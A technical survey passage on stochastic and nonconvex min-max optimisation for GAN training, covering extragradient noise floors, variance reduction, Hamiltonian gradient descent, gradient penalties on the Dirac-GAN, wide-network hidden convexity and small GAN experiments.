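Other noise vanishes at the solution. If the generator also learned a scale τ, so that G(z) = θ + τz, the gradient with respect to τ from one sample z would be −w'z. This gradient is random, but it is proportional to w, which is zero at the solution.

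The noise would vanish entirely at the solution only if the discriminator's gradient were zero there on every minibatch, not just on average. GAN minibatch noise is therefore closer to additive noise, plus some noise that vanishes at the solution. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) allows for both kinds by assuming that the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most a constant plus a multiple of the distance to the solution.

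### The error floor of extragradient

Take one singular direction σ and write its pair of parameters as a complex number c, as before. Let each gradient call add independent noise with mean zero and mean squared size s². (In this section, s is the noise level, not ησ.) With trial step γ, update step η, and noise ξ₁ and ξ₂ in the two calls, extragradient computes

w = (1 + iγσ)c + γξ₁,

c_new = c + iησw + ηξ₂ = (1 − ηγσ² + iησ)c + iηγσξ₁ + ηξ₂.

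The noise is independent of c, so the cross terms average to zero. With V = E|c|², this leaves

V_new = [(1 − ηγσ²)² + η²σ²]V + η²s²(1 + γ²σ²).

Setting V_new = V and collecting terms gives

V[2ηγσ² − η²σ²(1 + γ²σ²)] = η²s²(1 + γ²σ²),

V = ηs²(1 + γ²σ²) / (σ²[2γ − η(1 + γ²σ²)]).

This is the error floor, the mean squared distance at which the method settles. With equal steps it becomes

V = (s²/σ²)(1 + η²σ²)/(1 − η²σ²).

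As η shrinks, the floor approaches s²/σ², not zero. The contraction and the injected noise are both of order η², so a smaller step reduces them by the same factor. The optimistic gradient has the same limit because each noise term enters once with weight 2 and once with weight −1, for a net weight of 1. The noise therefore adds about η²s² per step, against a contraction of η²σ².

Changing the step size during training doesn't help. With equal steps and u = ησ, the recursion is

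V_new = (1 − u² + u⁴)V + (u² + u⁴)s²/σ².

If V is at least s²/σ², then V_new is at least (1 + 2u⁴)s²/σ². So if the mean squared distance starts above s²/σ², it never falls below that value, whatever the schedule. Hsieh and colleagues use the same recursion to prove that extragradient stays away from the solution of xy even when only one player's gradient is noisy.

The Gaussian GAN has this one-sided noise, with σ = 1 and s² = 2/B. For small steps, the rotation divides the error equally between the players, so the generator's mean squared error settles at 1/B per coordinate. With B = 64, each learned mean is typically off by 0.125, the same as the average of a single minibatch of real samples.

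Suppose the running example starts at distance 1, with s = 0.01 in each singular direction. The floor is about 101s², which corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of 0.1. Equal steps therefore reduce the error only tenfold, and nearly all the remaining error is in the weak direction.

### Separate trial and update steps

If η is much smaller than γ, the floor is approximately

V ≈ ηs²(1 + γ²σ²)/(2γσ²),

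which vanishes with η. The contraction is now about 2ηγσ², of first order in η, while the injected noise is still of second order. With γ = 1 and η = 0.01, the root-mean-square error on the running example falls to 0.0072. Cutting η by another factor of ten reduces it to 0.0023, but progress in the weak direction is ten times slower.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that, for monotone fields, the last iterate of this method converges to a solution with probability 1 if Σγ_tη_t is infinite while Ση_t² and Σγ_t²η_t are finite. Equal steps can't satisfy these conditions, because Σγ_tη_t and Ση_t² would then be the same sum. They also show that if the gradient norm is also at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the solution, steps of order t^(−1/3) for γ and t^(−2/3) for η give a mean squared distance of order t^(−1/3).

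For bilinear games, the rate improves to order 1/t with a constant trial step below 1/σmax and an update step proportional to 1/t. The proportionality constant must exceed a threshold that depends on σmin. This bound is asymptotic because it includes an unspecified o(1/t) term. Constant steps give an explicit finite-time bound, but only for convergence to a neighbourhood.

The recursion gives the leading constant. The best schedule for a single direction is η_t = 1/(γσ²t), and then

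V_t ≈ s²(1 + γ²σ²)/(γ²σ⁴t).

With γ = 1/σmax and the schedule tuned to the weak direction, a millionfold reduction on the running example takes about 10¹² iterations, compared with 2,805 without noise. A trial step of 100 cuts this to 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The theorem doesn't allow such a long step, but the step works when the field is linear and the noise is additive.

### When vanishing noise causes divergence

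Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, show that noise can cause divergence even if it vanishes at the solution. In their bilinear game, each of n data points involves only one pair of coordinates. Extragradient draws one minibatch for the trial step and another, independently, for the update. If each contains a fraction p of the data, a given pair of coordinates has three possible outcomes:

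- It is missing from the update minibatch and doesn't move.
- It is in the update minibatch but not the trial one. It then takes a plain GDA step, which multiplies its squared distance by 1 + η².
- It is in both and takes a proper extragradient step, with factor 1 − η² + η⁴.

Weighting these by their probabilities gives an average factor of

1 + pη²(1 − 2p + pη²).

This exceeds 1 for every step size if p ≤ 1/2, so the mean squared distance grows geometrically when a minibatch contains at most half the data. With p = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the root-mean-square distance grows 55-fold in 10,000 steps.

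Using the same minibatch for both calls eliminates the second outcome. The average factor becomes 1 − pη²(1 − η²), and the distance shrinks about 140-fold over the same 10,000 steps. With independent minibatches, separate step sizes also give linear convergence if η < 2pγ/(1 + pγ²).

With purely additive noise, by contrast, sharing the sample has no effect, because the injected noise is η(1 + iγσ)ξ and its mean squared size is still η²s²(1 + γ²σ²).

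Yoon and Loizou (2026) show in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities* that sharing a sample between the two steps can also do harm. In one of their examples, two equally likely samples have fields (ρI + (1 + ν)J)z and (−ρI + (1 − ν)J)z, where J is the rotation for σ = 1. The average field is Jz, as in the game xy. With independent samples, the average correction is ηγJ²z = −ηγz, which points inwards. With a shared sample, the same field is applied twice, and the average correction includes ηγ(ρ² − 1 − ν²)z. This term points outwards when ρ² > 1 + ν², whatever the ratio of the step sizes. Yoon and Loizou prove that the same-sample method can diverge with probability 1 even under a step-size rule that makes the independent-sample method converge.

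Such a failure can occur only if the players' own losses have curvature on individual samples that cancels on average. If every sample is bilinear, each matrix J_i is skew-symmetric, so J_i² always pulls inwards.

### Variance reduction

Chavdarova and colleagues propose storing a snapshot z_S of the parameters and the full gradient F(z_S), and estimating later gradients by

F_i(z) − F_i(z_S) + F(z_S),

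where F_i is the gradient field of sample i. On a bilinear game, the error of this estimate is (J_i − J)(z − z_S). The additive noise cancels exactly, and the rest vanishes as the iterate and the snapshot approach the same point. They recompute the snapshot about once per pass over the data, and estimate that a pass costs five times as much as with ordinary stochastic gradients.

"Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient" proves that the last iterate of its method converges linearly to the solution when each player's own loss has curvature, a condition that bilinear games don't meet. In the paper's experiments, a variant that occasionally restarts from the average iterate converged on a noisy bilinear game with 100 data points, but the paper doesn't prove that this variant converges. The method also assumes a finite data set, whereas a GAN's generator can draw unlimited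 new noise samples.

Loizou, Berard and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games*, do prove convergence on bilinear games. Their method is a stochastic version of Hamiltonian gradient descent, which steps along −J'F(z). Averaging J_i'F_i(z) over single samples would give the wrong answer, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. They therefore draw two independent samples i and j and use

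½[J_i'F_j(z) + J_j'F_i(z)],

which has the correct mean. Both the matrix and the linear terms may vary between samples, so the noise can be additive, vanishing or both.

The inward pull is now of first order in the step size δ and the injected noise of second order, so the floor is proportional to δ. If δ eventually decreases like 1/t, they prove for the last iterate that

E‖z_t − z*‖² ≤ 8v/(σmin⁴t) + 16K²‖z_0 − z*‖²/(e²t²),

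where v is the variance of the gradient estimate at the solution and K is a condition number, rounded up, that accounts for differences between samples. This is an explicit finite-time bound, valid from step 4K on, and the limit is the solution itself.

Adding snapshots makes the convergence linear. The published theorem sets the step size to 1/(6σmax²), where σmax is taken from the average game. This step is too large when the samples differ strongly. In the paper's 100-sample test game, the step size is 1,667, and one unlucky draw multiplies a coordinate's distance from the snapshot by more than 1,000. The limit on the step size has to be based on the steepest pair of samples instead.

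### Averaging and restarts

Averaging removes additive noise without shrinking the step. Adding up T extragradient updates gives, for the average trial point w̄ and the average update noise ξ̄,

iσw̄ = (c_T − c_0)/(ηT) − ξ̄.

The first term on the right shrinks like 1/T because c_T stays bounded in mean square. The second has mean squared size s²/T, so the squared error of the average is about s²/(σ²T). In the running example, a millionfold reduction takes about 10¹⁰ iterations, a hundredth as many as the last iterate takes with γ = 1/σmax.

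Li, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games*, prove such a bound for same-sample extragradient when the matrix is random too. If only the linear terms are noisy, with total variance v, their bound on the average's mean squared distance is close to

32κ²‖z_0‖²/(T + 1)² + 18v/(σmin²(T + 1)).

They also prove that the last iterate reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size doesn't depend on the step size. In their experiments in 100 dimensions, cutting the step size from 0.01 to 0.0025 didn't bring the last iterate any closer to the equilibrium, but reducing the additive noise did. Their proofs assume that the noise in the matrix is independent of the noise in the linear terms. When both come from the same minibatch, a correlation between them can shift the point around which the iterates settle.

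Restarting from the average speeds up the early phase. A run of about 2eκ iterations takes the weakest direction through nearly a full cycle, and the run's average is closer to the solution than its starting point by a factor of e. Without noise, their theorem guarantees a millionfold reduction on the running example after 14 runs of 55 iterations, or 1,540 calls. Li and colleagues extend this order-κ rate to noise that vanishes at the solution. With additive noise, restarts remove the influence of the starting point exponentially fast, but the remaining error decreases only like v/T. The output is still an average, so the earlier objection to averaging network weights applies.

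| Method | Noise | Iterate | Limit on a bilinear game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, equal steps (Hsieh and colleagues) | additive | last | stays away from the solution |
| Separate constant steps (Hsieh and colleagues) | both kinds | last | neighbourhood |
| Separate steps, η of order 1/t (Hsieh and colleagues) | both kinds | last | solution |
| Extragradient, independent small minibatches (Chavdarova and colleagues) | vanishing | last | diverges |
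| Variance-reduced extragradient (Chavdarova and colleagues) | both kinds | last | no proof |
| Hamiltonian, constant step (Loizou and colleagues) | both kinds | last | neighbourhood |
| Hamiltonian, decreasing step or snapshots (Loizou and colleagues) | both kinds | last | solution |
| Same-sample extragradient (Li and colleagues) | both kinds | last | neighbourhood of fixed size |
| The same, averaged or restarted (Li and colleagues) | both kinds | average | solution |

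### Last-iterate rates for all convex-concave games

Recent work seeks last-iterate rates under noise that don't depend on σmin. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, add an anchor to plain stochastic GDA:

z_{t+1} = (1 − β_t)z_t + β_tz_0 − η_t(F(z_t) + noise),

with β_t of order 1/t and η_t of order t^(−3/4), followed by a projection if there are constraints. They prove that the expected gradient norm of the last iterate is of order t^(−1/4), or a corresponding measure under constraints. The noise variance may grow with the squared distance from the starting point. The bound holds at every step, without fixing the length of the run in advance.

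In a bilinear game, the exponent comes from balancing two errors. The anchor holds the iterate at a point where the gradient norm is about β_t/η_t times the starting distance, and the noise adds an error of about s·η_t/√(2β_t). Both are of order t^(−1/4). Longer steps would reduce the first error and increase the second.

For unconstrained games, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) credits the same rate to other work from that year. Kim and Alacaoglu report that the best earlier rate for constrained games without a fixed run length was t^(−1/5). They improve their own rate to t^(−1/2) with variance reduction, which evaluates two stochastic gradients per step.

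Anchoring is slow on a well-conditioned game, as it is in the noise-free case. The anchor alone would keep the running example above the millionfold target for about 10²⁹ steps.

In games with bandit feedback, each player observes only the payoff of the move just made, which is less information than a noisy gradient. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability on bounded convex sets. The best earlier rate for this setting was T^(−1/6), and it held only in expectation.

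## Which proofs carry over to neural-network GANs

Neural networks make the gradient field nonlinear. Whether a convergence proof still applies then depends on which property of the bilinear game it used.

| What the proof needs | What rests on it | In a neural-network GAN |
|---|---|---|
| F is linear everywhere | Chebyshev schedules, conjugate gradients, exact step counts | fails away from the solution |
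| The method's eigenvalues at the solution lie inside the unit circle | asymptotic exponents | can hold, but only near a solution |
| F is monotone | rates of 1/√T and 1/T that don't depend on κ | fails even for linear networks |
| ½‖F‖² has a steep slope wherever F is not small | linear rate of Hamiltonian gradient descent | can hold near solutions, but fails further away even in small examples |

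The lower bounds carry over without such a test, because a class of games that includes the bilinear ones is at least as hard. Azizian and colleagues note that their rates hold only locally for nonlinear games, while their lower bounds still hold globally.

Linearity is the most fragile of the four properties. In the Chebyshev slingshot schedule for the running example, the pair of steps with h = 9.9 multiplies an error along σ = 1 by about 97, and another pair, with h close to 1, removes that error. If the singular value changes between the two pairs, as it does when F is nonlinear, some of the error remains.

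### Near a solution

A method can be written as z ← V(z), with the solution at the origin and M the matrix of derivatives of V there. Azizian and colleagues quote a theorem of Polyak: if V is continuously differentiable and the spectral radius ρ(M) < ρ* < 1, then from any start close enough to the solution, the error after t steps is of order (ρ* + ε)^t for any ε > 0. The spectral calculations of the earlier sections therefore hold near any solution where the Jacobian of F is close to J. The theorem gives no bound on how close the start must be or how many steps it takes to get that close, so it can't be used to bound the total number of training steps.

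An estimate of the region is possible if one knows how nonlinear V is. Suppose that the Jacobian at the solution is exactly J and that the derivative of V changes at a rate of at most H. One step of extragradient then multiplies the distance by at most ρ(M) + H‖z‖/2, so the distance falls as long as

‖z‖ < 2(1 − ρ(M))/H.

With the best equal steps, 1 − ρ(M) is about 1/(2κ²), so the guaranteed radius is about 1/(κ²H), or 0.01/H for κ = 10 and 0.0001/H for κ = 100. The true region may be much larger, but for a neural network even H is usually unknown.

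The same small margin limits how far the eigenvalues can move. Let an eigenvalue of the Jacobian be −δ + iσ instead of iσ. For small ησ, extragradient multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − η²σ² + 2ηδ, so it converges only if δ < ησ²/2. In the weakest direction, with η just below 1/σmax, this becomes

δ < σmax/(2κ²),

or 0.5% of σmax for κ = 10 and 0.005% for κ = 100.

At a saddle point δ can't be positive, because each player's loss has zero or positive curvature in that player's own variables. It can be positive a short distance away, or at a stationary point that isn't a saddle point. In the game −0.05x² + 0.05y² + xy, each player's loss is highest at the origin if the other player stays there, but extragradient with η = 0.5 still converges to the origin, shrinking the distance by 2.7% per step. The same effect that makes extragradient converge on bilinear games can therefore make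 it converge to points where either player could do better by moving.

Momentum on the differenced field G tolerates a larger δ. The eigenvalue −δ + iσ of F becomes σ² − δ² + 2iδσ for G, and Azizian and colleagues show that the faster rate still holds with imaginary parts of order σminσmax, if the step size and momentum allow for them. So δ can be of order σmax/κ. Larger imaginary parts slow the method gradually. For example, when they are of order σmax²/√κ, it needs order κ^1.5 iterations. But this tolerance is the same for either sign of δ, so the accelerated method is even less selective about which stationary points it converges to.

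Liang and Stokes prove a local theorem with an explicit region, for solutions where both players' losses have curvature of the right sign. Take a ball of radius r around the solution. Let √α be the smallest own curvature anywhere in the ball, and let β be the largest squared singular value of the Jacobian. Simultaneous GDA with step size √α/β then comes within ε of the solution after

2(β/α) ln(r/ε)

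steps. Each step brings the parameters closer, so they never leave the ball. On the game (m/2)(x² − y²) + xy, this gives about 2,800 steps for a millionfold reduction when m = 0.1, and 276,000 when m = 0.01. As m tends to zero and the game becomes bilinear, the bound becomes infinite.

### The Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty

The Dirac-GAN of Mescheder and colleagues has one generator parameter, θ, and one discriminator parameter, ψ. Its objective is g(ψθ) plus a constant, where g(t) = t for the Wasserstein loss and g(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) for the original GAN loss. For either loss, the field F = g'(ψθ)·(ψ, −θ) is perpendicular to (θ, ψ), as in a bilinear game. Simultaneous GDA therefore multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η²g'(ψθ)² at each step, and it diverges from every starting point except the solution.

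Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to the discriminator. When the generator already matches the data, at θ = 0, every slope ψ gives the same objective, so nothing pushes ψ back to zero. They remedy this by subtracting a gradient penalty, (γ/2)ψ², from the discriminator's objective. The eigenvalues of the training dynamics change from ±ig'(0) to

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − g'(0)²).

For the Wasserstein loss and γ < 2, simultaneous GDA now multiplies the error by a factor whose square is 1 − ηγ + η², so it converges for η < γ. At γ = 2 and η = 1, both eigenvalues of the update matrix are zero. From θ = 1 and ψ = −1, the first step goes to (2, 2) and the second reaches the solution.

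The penalty also helps far from the solution. In continuous time, the squared distance to the solution falls at a rate of 2γψ², and it can't stop falling unless both parameters are zero. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) describes this global convergence as known and extends it to penalties whose weights don't sum to one.

When a game has several singular values, a penalty removes the instability but not the poor conditioning. In the running example, the discriminator receives the second coordinate at a tenth of its scale, so a penalty on its slope with respect to the data is (γ/2)σ²b² in each direction. The squared per-step contraction factor is then 1 − ησ²(γ − η). With γ = 2 and η = 1, this is 0 in the strong direction and 0.99 in the weak one. A millionfold reduction therefore takes about 2,750 steps, and the number of steps is still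 of order κ².

Not every constraint on the slope has this effect. Mescheder and colleagues show that the Wasserstein GAN with a bounded slope generally doesn't converge on this example if the discriminator makes a fixed number of updates per generator update. The discriminator's optimal slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, and a fixed number of small steps can't follow the jump. They find that training also fails to converge with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0.

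### When the data supply the curvature

The original GAN loss can also converge without a penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove that GDA in continuous time converges exponentially near an equilibrium under four conditions:

- The generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator outputs zero on it (zero here means even odds).
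- The loss satisfies g'(0) ≠ 0 and g''(0) < 0.
- Any small change of parameters that leaves the set of equilibria registers at second order in how far the discriminator is from zero or the generator is from the data.
- Every nearby generator puts its samples in the same region of space as the data.

At such an equilibrium, the Jacobian of the dynamics has the blocks

[ 2g''(0)K, g'(0)C ; −g'(0)C', 0 ],

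with the discriminator's parameters first. K averages the products of the discriminator's parameter gradients over the data, and C measures how the generator's parameters affect the discriminator's gradient. The generator's own block is zero, because every generator scores the same against a discriminator that outputs zero. The off-diagonal blocks form a bilinear game, and K supplies the damping. For the Wasserstein loss, g''(0) = 0 and only the bilinear game remains. Nagarajan and Kolter accordingly construct Wasserstein GANs that cycle forever.

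The Gaussian GAN shows how much damping to expect. Let the data have mean zero and standard deviation s in each coordinate, and let the generator shift noise of the same width. With the original loss, g'(0) = 1/2 and g''(0) = −1/4, so K = s² and the eigenvalues are

−s²/4 ± √(s⁴/16 − 1/4).

Near the solution, simultaneous GDA with its best step size, η = s², multiplies the squared error by 1 − s⁴/4 at each step. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes 96 steps when s = 1 and 1.1 million when s = 0.1. As s tends to zero, the game approaches the Dirac-GAN. Even in that limit, extragradient achieves the same reduction in about 190 gradient calls, because its convergence doesn't depend on the damping.

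Methods designed for bilinear games thus matter most in directions where the data vary little. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image data usually have such directions, because images occupy a small part of pixel space. Adding Gaussian noise to real and generated samples spreads the data out. In the Dirac-GAN, this produces the same eigenvalues, with s as the noise level. The rotation disappears at s = √2, but with the Wasserstein loss, noise adds no damping.

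### Curves of solutions

Polyak's theorem assumes an isolated solution, but overparameterised networks don't have one. Suppose the generator's shift is a product of two weights, ab, and the data are at 1. With a linear discriminator, the Wasserstein objective is w(1 − ab), and every point with w = 0 and ab = 1 is a solution. F is zero along this curve, so its Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue there, and M has an eigenvalue of 1. The rescalings and reorderings of neurons described earlier create many such redundancies in larger networks.

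Nagarajan and Kolter deal with this by allowing flat subspaces of equilibria and measuring the distance to the subspace. Mescheder and colleagues allow curved sets of equilibria. They prove that simultaneous and alternating GDA, with a gradient penalty on real or generated data, converge locally to the set at a linear rate. Their theorem doesn't require nearby generators to cover the same region as the data, but it does require the discriminator to be zero in a neighbourhood of the data. The step size must be "small enough", but the theorem doesn't give a threshold or specify the region of convergence.

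When the solutions form a curve, the speed also depends on which solution training reaches. In the two-weight example, the singular value that couples the players is √(a² + b²). It is 1.4 at (1, 1) and 10 at (10, 0.1), so extragradient's step size limit drops from 0.71 to 0.10. A game like this has no single κ that could be used to choose a step size in advance.

### Without monotonicity

Monotonicity would give finite-time bounds from any starting point and for any κ, but GANs lack it even when both networks are linear. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that the original loss applies the concave function g to an expression that is linear in each network's parameters. The generator therefore minimises a concave function. In the Dirac-GAN, the loss's curvature in the generator's parameter θ is ψ²g''(ψθ), which is negative whenever ψ isn't zero, however close the parameters are to the solution.

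The Dirac-GAN does satisfy a weaker property, the Minty condition. It requires F(z)'(z − z*) ≥ 0 only for comparisons with the solution z*, not between every pair of points. Here the left side is exactly zero, and extragradient obeys the same formula as on a bilinear game. With trial step γ, update step η, and g' evaluated at the current point (p) and the trial point (q), each step multiplies the squared distance by

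(1 − ηγpq)² + η²q².

For the original loss, with η = γ = 0.5 and a starting distance of at most 1, p lies between 0.37 and 0.63, and so does q, up to rounding. The factor is then at most 0.985, which guarantees a millionfold reduction within about 1,800 iterations. The local exponent gives an estimate of 460. This small nonlinear GAN therefore has a finite-time bound that holds in an explicit region.

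Other nonconvex games trap the same methods in cycles. Consider

xy + ε[φ(x) − φ(y)], φ(x) = 2x² − (5/3)x⁴ + (4/15)x⁶.

For small ε, the origin is the only stationary point, and it is a local saddle point. Averaged over one turn around the origin, the terms in φ change the distance r from the origin at a relative rate of −ε(r² − 1)(r² − 4). They move the players inwards when r < 1, outwards when 1 < r < 2, and inwards again when r > 2. Extragradient also moves the players inwards, at a relative rate of η/2. With ε = 0.005 and η = 0.0125, the two effects balance at r² = 1.5 and r² = 3.5. Players who start outside the inner circle end up going round the outer one, at a distance of about 1.87, and never reach the saddle point. For small steps, the optimistic gradient has the same inward effect as extragradient and fails to reach the saddle point in the same way.

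A longer step frees extragradient from this cycle: the balance disappears once η exceeds 4.5ε. The weak Minty condition turns this observation into a theorem. It lets the inner product be slightly negative,

F(z)'(z − z*) ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖²,

for some ρ ≥ 0 and every z. (In this condition ρ is a constant, not a spectral radius.) If F is L-Lipschitz and the trial step γ is at most 1/L, the trial point w satisfies

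F(w)'(z − z*) ≥ (γ/2 − ρ)‖F(w)‖².

Expanding the squared distance after the update then gives

‖z_new − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(γ − 2ρ − η)‖F(w)‖².

So the distance never increases if γ > 2ρ and η ≤ γ − 2ρ. With η = (γ − 2ρ)/2, summing over T steps shows that at least one trial point has a gradient norm of at most 2D/((γ − 2ρ)√T), where D is the starting distance. In the cycling game, ρ is about 3ε, so the trial step γ has to exceed roughly 6ε.

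This finite-time bound for a class of nonconvex games covers the best trial point, not the last iterate. It also requires a single solution z* that satisfies the inequality against every other point. Nobody can check this condition for a large GAN, where L and ρ are unknown. A γ above 2ρ may also exceed 1/L.

### Descent on the gradient norm

Hamiltonian gradient descent avoids monotonicity by minimising H(z) = ½‖F(z)‖², which is zero exactly at the stationary points. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, give conditions under which it converges linearly from any start. Let D be the Jacobian of F at z. If every eigenvalue of DD' is at least α, everywhere, then

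½‖∇H‖² = ½‖D'F‖² ≥ αH.

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition: the slope can be small only where H itself is small. If the slope of H changes at a rate of at most B, gradient descent with step size 1/B then gives

‖F(z_t)‖ ≤ (1 − α/B)^(t/2) ‖F(z_0)‖.

On a bilinear game, α = σmin² and B = σmax², so the running example takes 2,750 steps, with two gradient calls per step.

The condition on D holds if the game is "sufficiently bilinear". Let the matrix of cross-derivatives between the players be square, with singular values between σmin > 0 and σmax at every point. Let the players' own curvatures be at most L in absolute value, and at least m₁ and m₂. The requirement is

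(σmin² + m₁²)(σmin² + m₂²) > 4L²σmax².

For a constant coupling c·x'y with m₁ = m₂ = 0, this condition becomes c > 2L. For example, f(x) + 3L·x'y − h(y) meets it for any convex f and h with curvature up to L, including functions that are flat in places. Abernethy and colleagues describe their result as the first last-iterate rate for games that are neither strongly convex nor linear in either player. Their nonconvex example, with L = 3 and c = 4, doesn't meet the condition, because the left-hand side is 256 and the right-hand side, 4L²σmax², is 576. They compute the right-hand side as 192. The example would meet the condition with c = 7.

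The Dirac-GAN satisfies the condition near its solution for either loss, even with a small regulariser added. Overparameterised GANs do not, because D is singular wherever solutions form a curve. If the two networks have different numbers of parameters, the matrix of cross-derivatives isn't square. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition itself can still hold near a curve of solutions, as it does in the two-weight example. In that example it fails further away, at a = b = 0, where H has zero slope although F isn't zero.

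The more basic objection, already raised for consensus optimisation, is that the method moves towards any stationary point. Let the players control x = u³ − 3u and y = v³ − 3v in the game xy. At u = v = 1 both gradients vanish, although x = y = −2 and the first player is at a maximum of its own loss. Hamiltonian gradient descent converges to this point from nearby. It can also stop when the problem has no stationary point. If a single player minimises u³/3 + u, then F = u² + 1 is never zero, but the method stops at u = 0, where H is smallest.

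Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, therefore keep F in the update and choose the sign of the correction with a test that distinguishes stable from unstable points. Abernethy and colleagues adapt the test to Hamiltonian descent, so that the method descends on H near a strict saddle point and ascends near its opposite, where both players are at their worst. This gives only local stability, so the global rate no longer holds. Consensus optimisation has the same linear rate as plain Hamiltonian descent if its penalty weight is large enough.

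### How hard the general problem is

No method can be both fast and reliable on all nonconvex games, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. If y doesn't affect the objective, finding a saddle point means finding the global minimum of an arbitrary function of x, which is NP-hard in general. Balduzzi and colleagues also recall that finding equilibria of general games is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions but no known efficient algorithm. That result doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games in which the players choose probabilities over actions, because linear programming solves these efficiently.

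Nonconvex games may also have no saddle point. If one player chooses x to minimize (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximize it, with both numbers between −1 and 1, the first player can improve whenever x and y differ, and the second can improve whenever they are equal. Because of these worst cases, any global guarantee has to assume some structure, though they don't show that a typical GAN is hard to train.

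### Wide networks and hidden convexity

That structure could be a simple game hidden behind the networks. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies objectives that are convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, but neither convex nor concave in the weights. Hidden structure isn't enough by itself. The paper reviews earlier work in which plain GDA cycles or diverges on such games, and constructions in which a rank-deficient Jacobian leads it to spurious solutions. It then gives conditions, including sufficiently wide networks, under which alternating GDA avoids these failures.

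The objective must have the form

I₁(X) + I₂(X, Y) − I₃(Y),

where X and Y are the outputs of the two networks on a fixed data set. I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, and I₂ is bilinear. Each network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and its weights start from suitably scaled normal distributions. With n data points of dimension d, the hidden layer needs a width of order n³/d, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the curvature of I₁ and I₃. The players use alternating GDA with full gradients and fixed, unequal step sizes. With high probability, the last iterate then converges to a saddle point at a linear rate, and the number of steps grows like (L/μ)³ log(1/ε), where μ is the hidden curvature.

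In the proof, strong convexity in the outputs gives each player a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the weights, with a constant proportional to the square of the smallest singular value of its network's Jacobian. Random initialisation makes that singular value large at the start, and it stays large within a certain distance of the initial weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then show that the training steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite. In a wide enough network, this length is less than the distance at which the Jacobian could degenerate. Unlike a local theorem, the result applies from a starting point that training can use.

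The required width is far larger than in practical networks. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, n³/d is about 4 × 10¹⁰ hidden units, which means more than 10¹⁴ weights in the first layer. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis name architecture as the main gap between their theorem and practice, where networks are deep and often not fully connected.

GANs differ from the theorem's setting in more than size. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list GANs as an example of hidden convexity by treating the generator's probability density as its output. The objective is then linear in that density, but the theorem requires strong convexity. The coupling isn't bilinear either, because the density multiplies log(1 − D). A GAN's generator also outputs samples, not densities, and the discriminator takes those samples as its input, whereas the theorem evaluates both networks on fixed data. The theorem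 therefore doesn't cover GANs as people train them, nor does it cover a purely bilinear hidden game, where the strong-convexity constant μ is zero. For a related problem, in which the players adjust the inputs of fixed random networks, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add a small quadratic term to each player's loss and obtain an approximate saddle point of the regularised game.

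## What experiments on GANs show

No theorem ranks the methods on ordinary neural networks, so they can only be ranked by experiment. If the bilinear results carry over, simultaneous GDA and positive momentum should do badly, alternating updates should help, and extragradient, consensus optimisation and the optimistic gradient should all converge. The experiments mostly support the predictions about momentum and alternation, but the ranking of the other methods changes from task to task.

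### Small tests with a known answer

Liang and Stokes compared the methods on two Wasserstein GANs, with simultaneous updates, a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and 16 random seeds. In the first test, a linear generator had to learn the covariance matrix of a two-dimensional normal distribution, against a discriminator with one hidden layer of 128 units. After 100,000 iterations, consensus optimisation had come closest to the true matrix. In the second test, the data were eight narrow normal distributions spaced around a circle, and both networks had four hidden layers. After 50,000 iterations, consensus optimisation was no longer ahead of the other methods.

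The bilinear formulas explain the first result better than the second. With η = 0.001 and σ = 1, simultaneous GDA increases the distance to the solution by only 5% over 100,000 steps, and the optimistic gradient method reduces it by only 5%. Consensus optimisation, with the penalty weight of 1 that Liang and Stokes used, reduces the distance a millionfold in just 13,800 steps, because its inward pull is proportional to η rather than η². The bilinear model therefore predicts a large lead for consensus optimisation at these settings, but this prediction failed on the eight-Gaussian task. Comparing the methods by iteration count also favours consensus optimisation, because it does more computation per iteration.

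Daskalakis and colleagues ran a similar covariance test under conditions more favorable to the optimistic gradient. They used a quadratic discriminator, a step size of 0.1, and a small quadratic penalty on both players' parameters. The optimistic gradient settled within 500 steps, while GDA kept oscillating. The optimistic gradient's accumulated inward pull, which is proportional to η²T, was 50 times as large as in Liang and Stokes's test.

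Solving the game may also not be enough to learn the data. Liang and Stokes point out that in their covariance game the generator can be at an equilibrium with the wrong covariance matrix, depending on the rank of the discriminator's weights. A method that converges quickly to such an equilibrium can still score badly.

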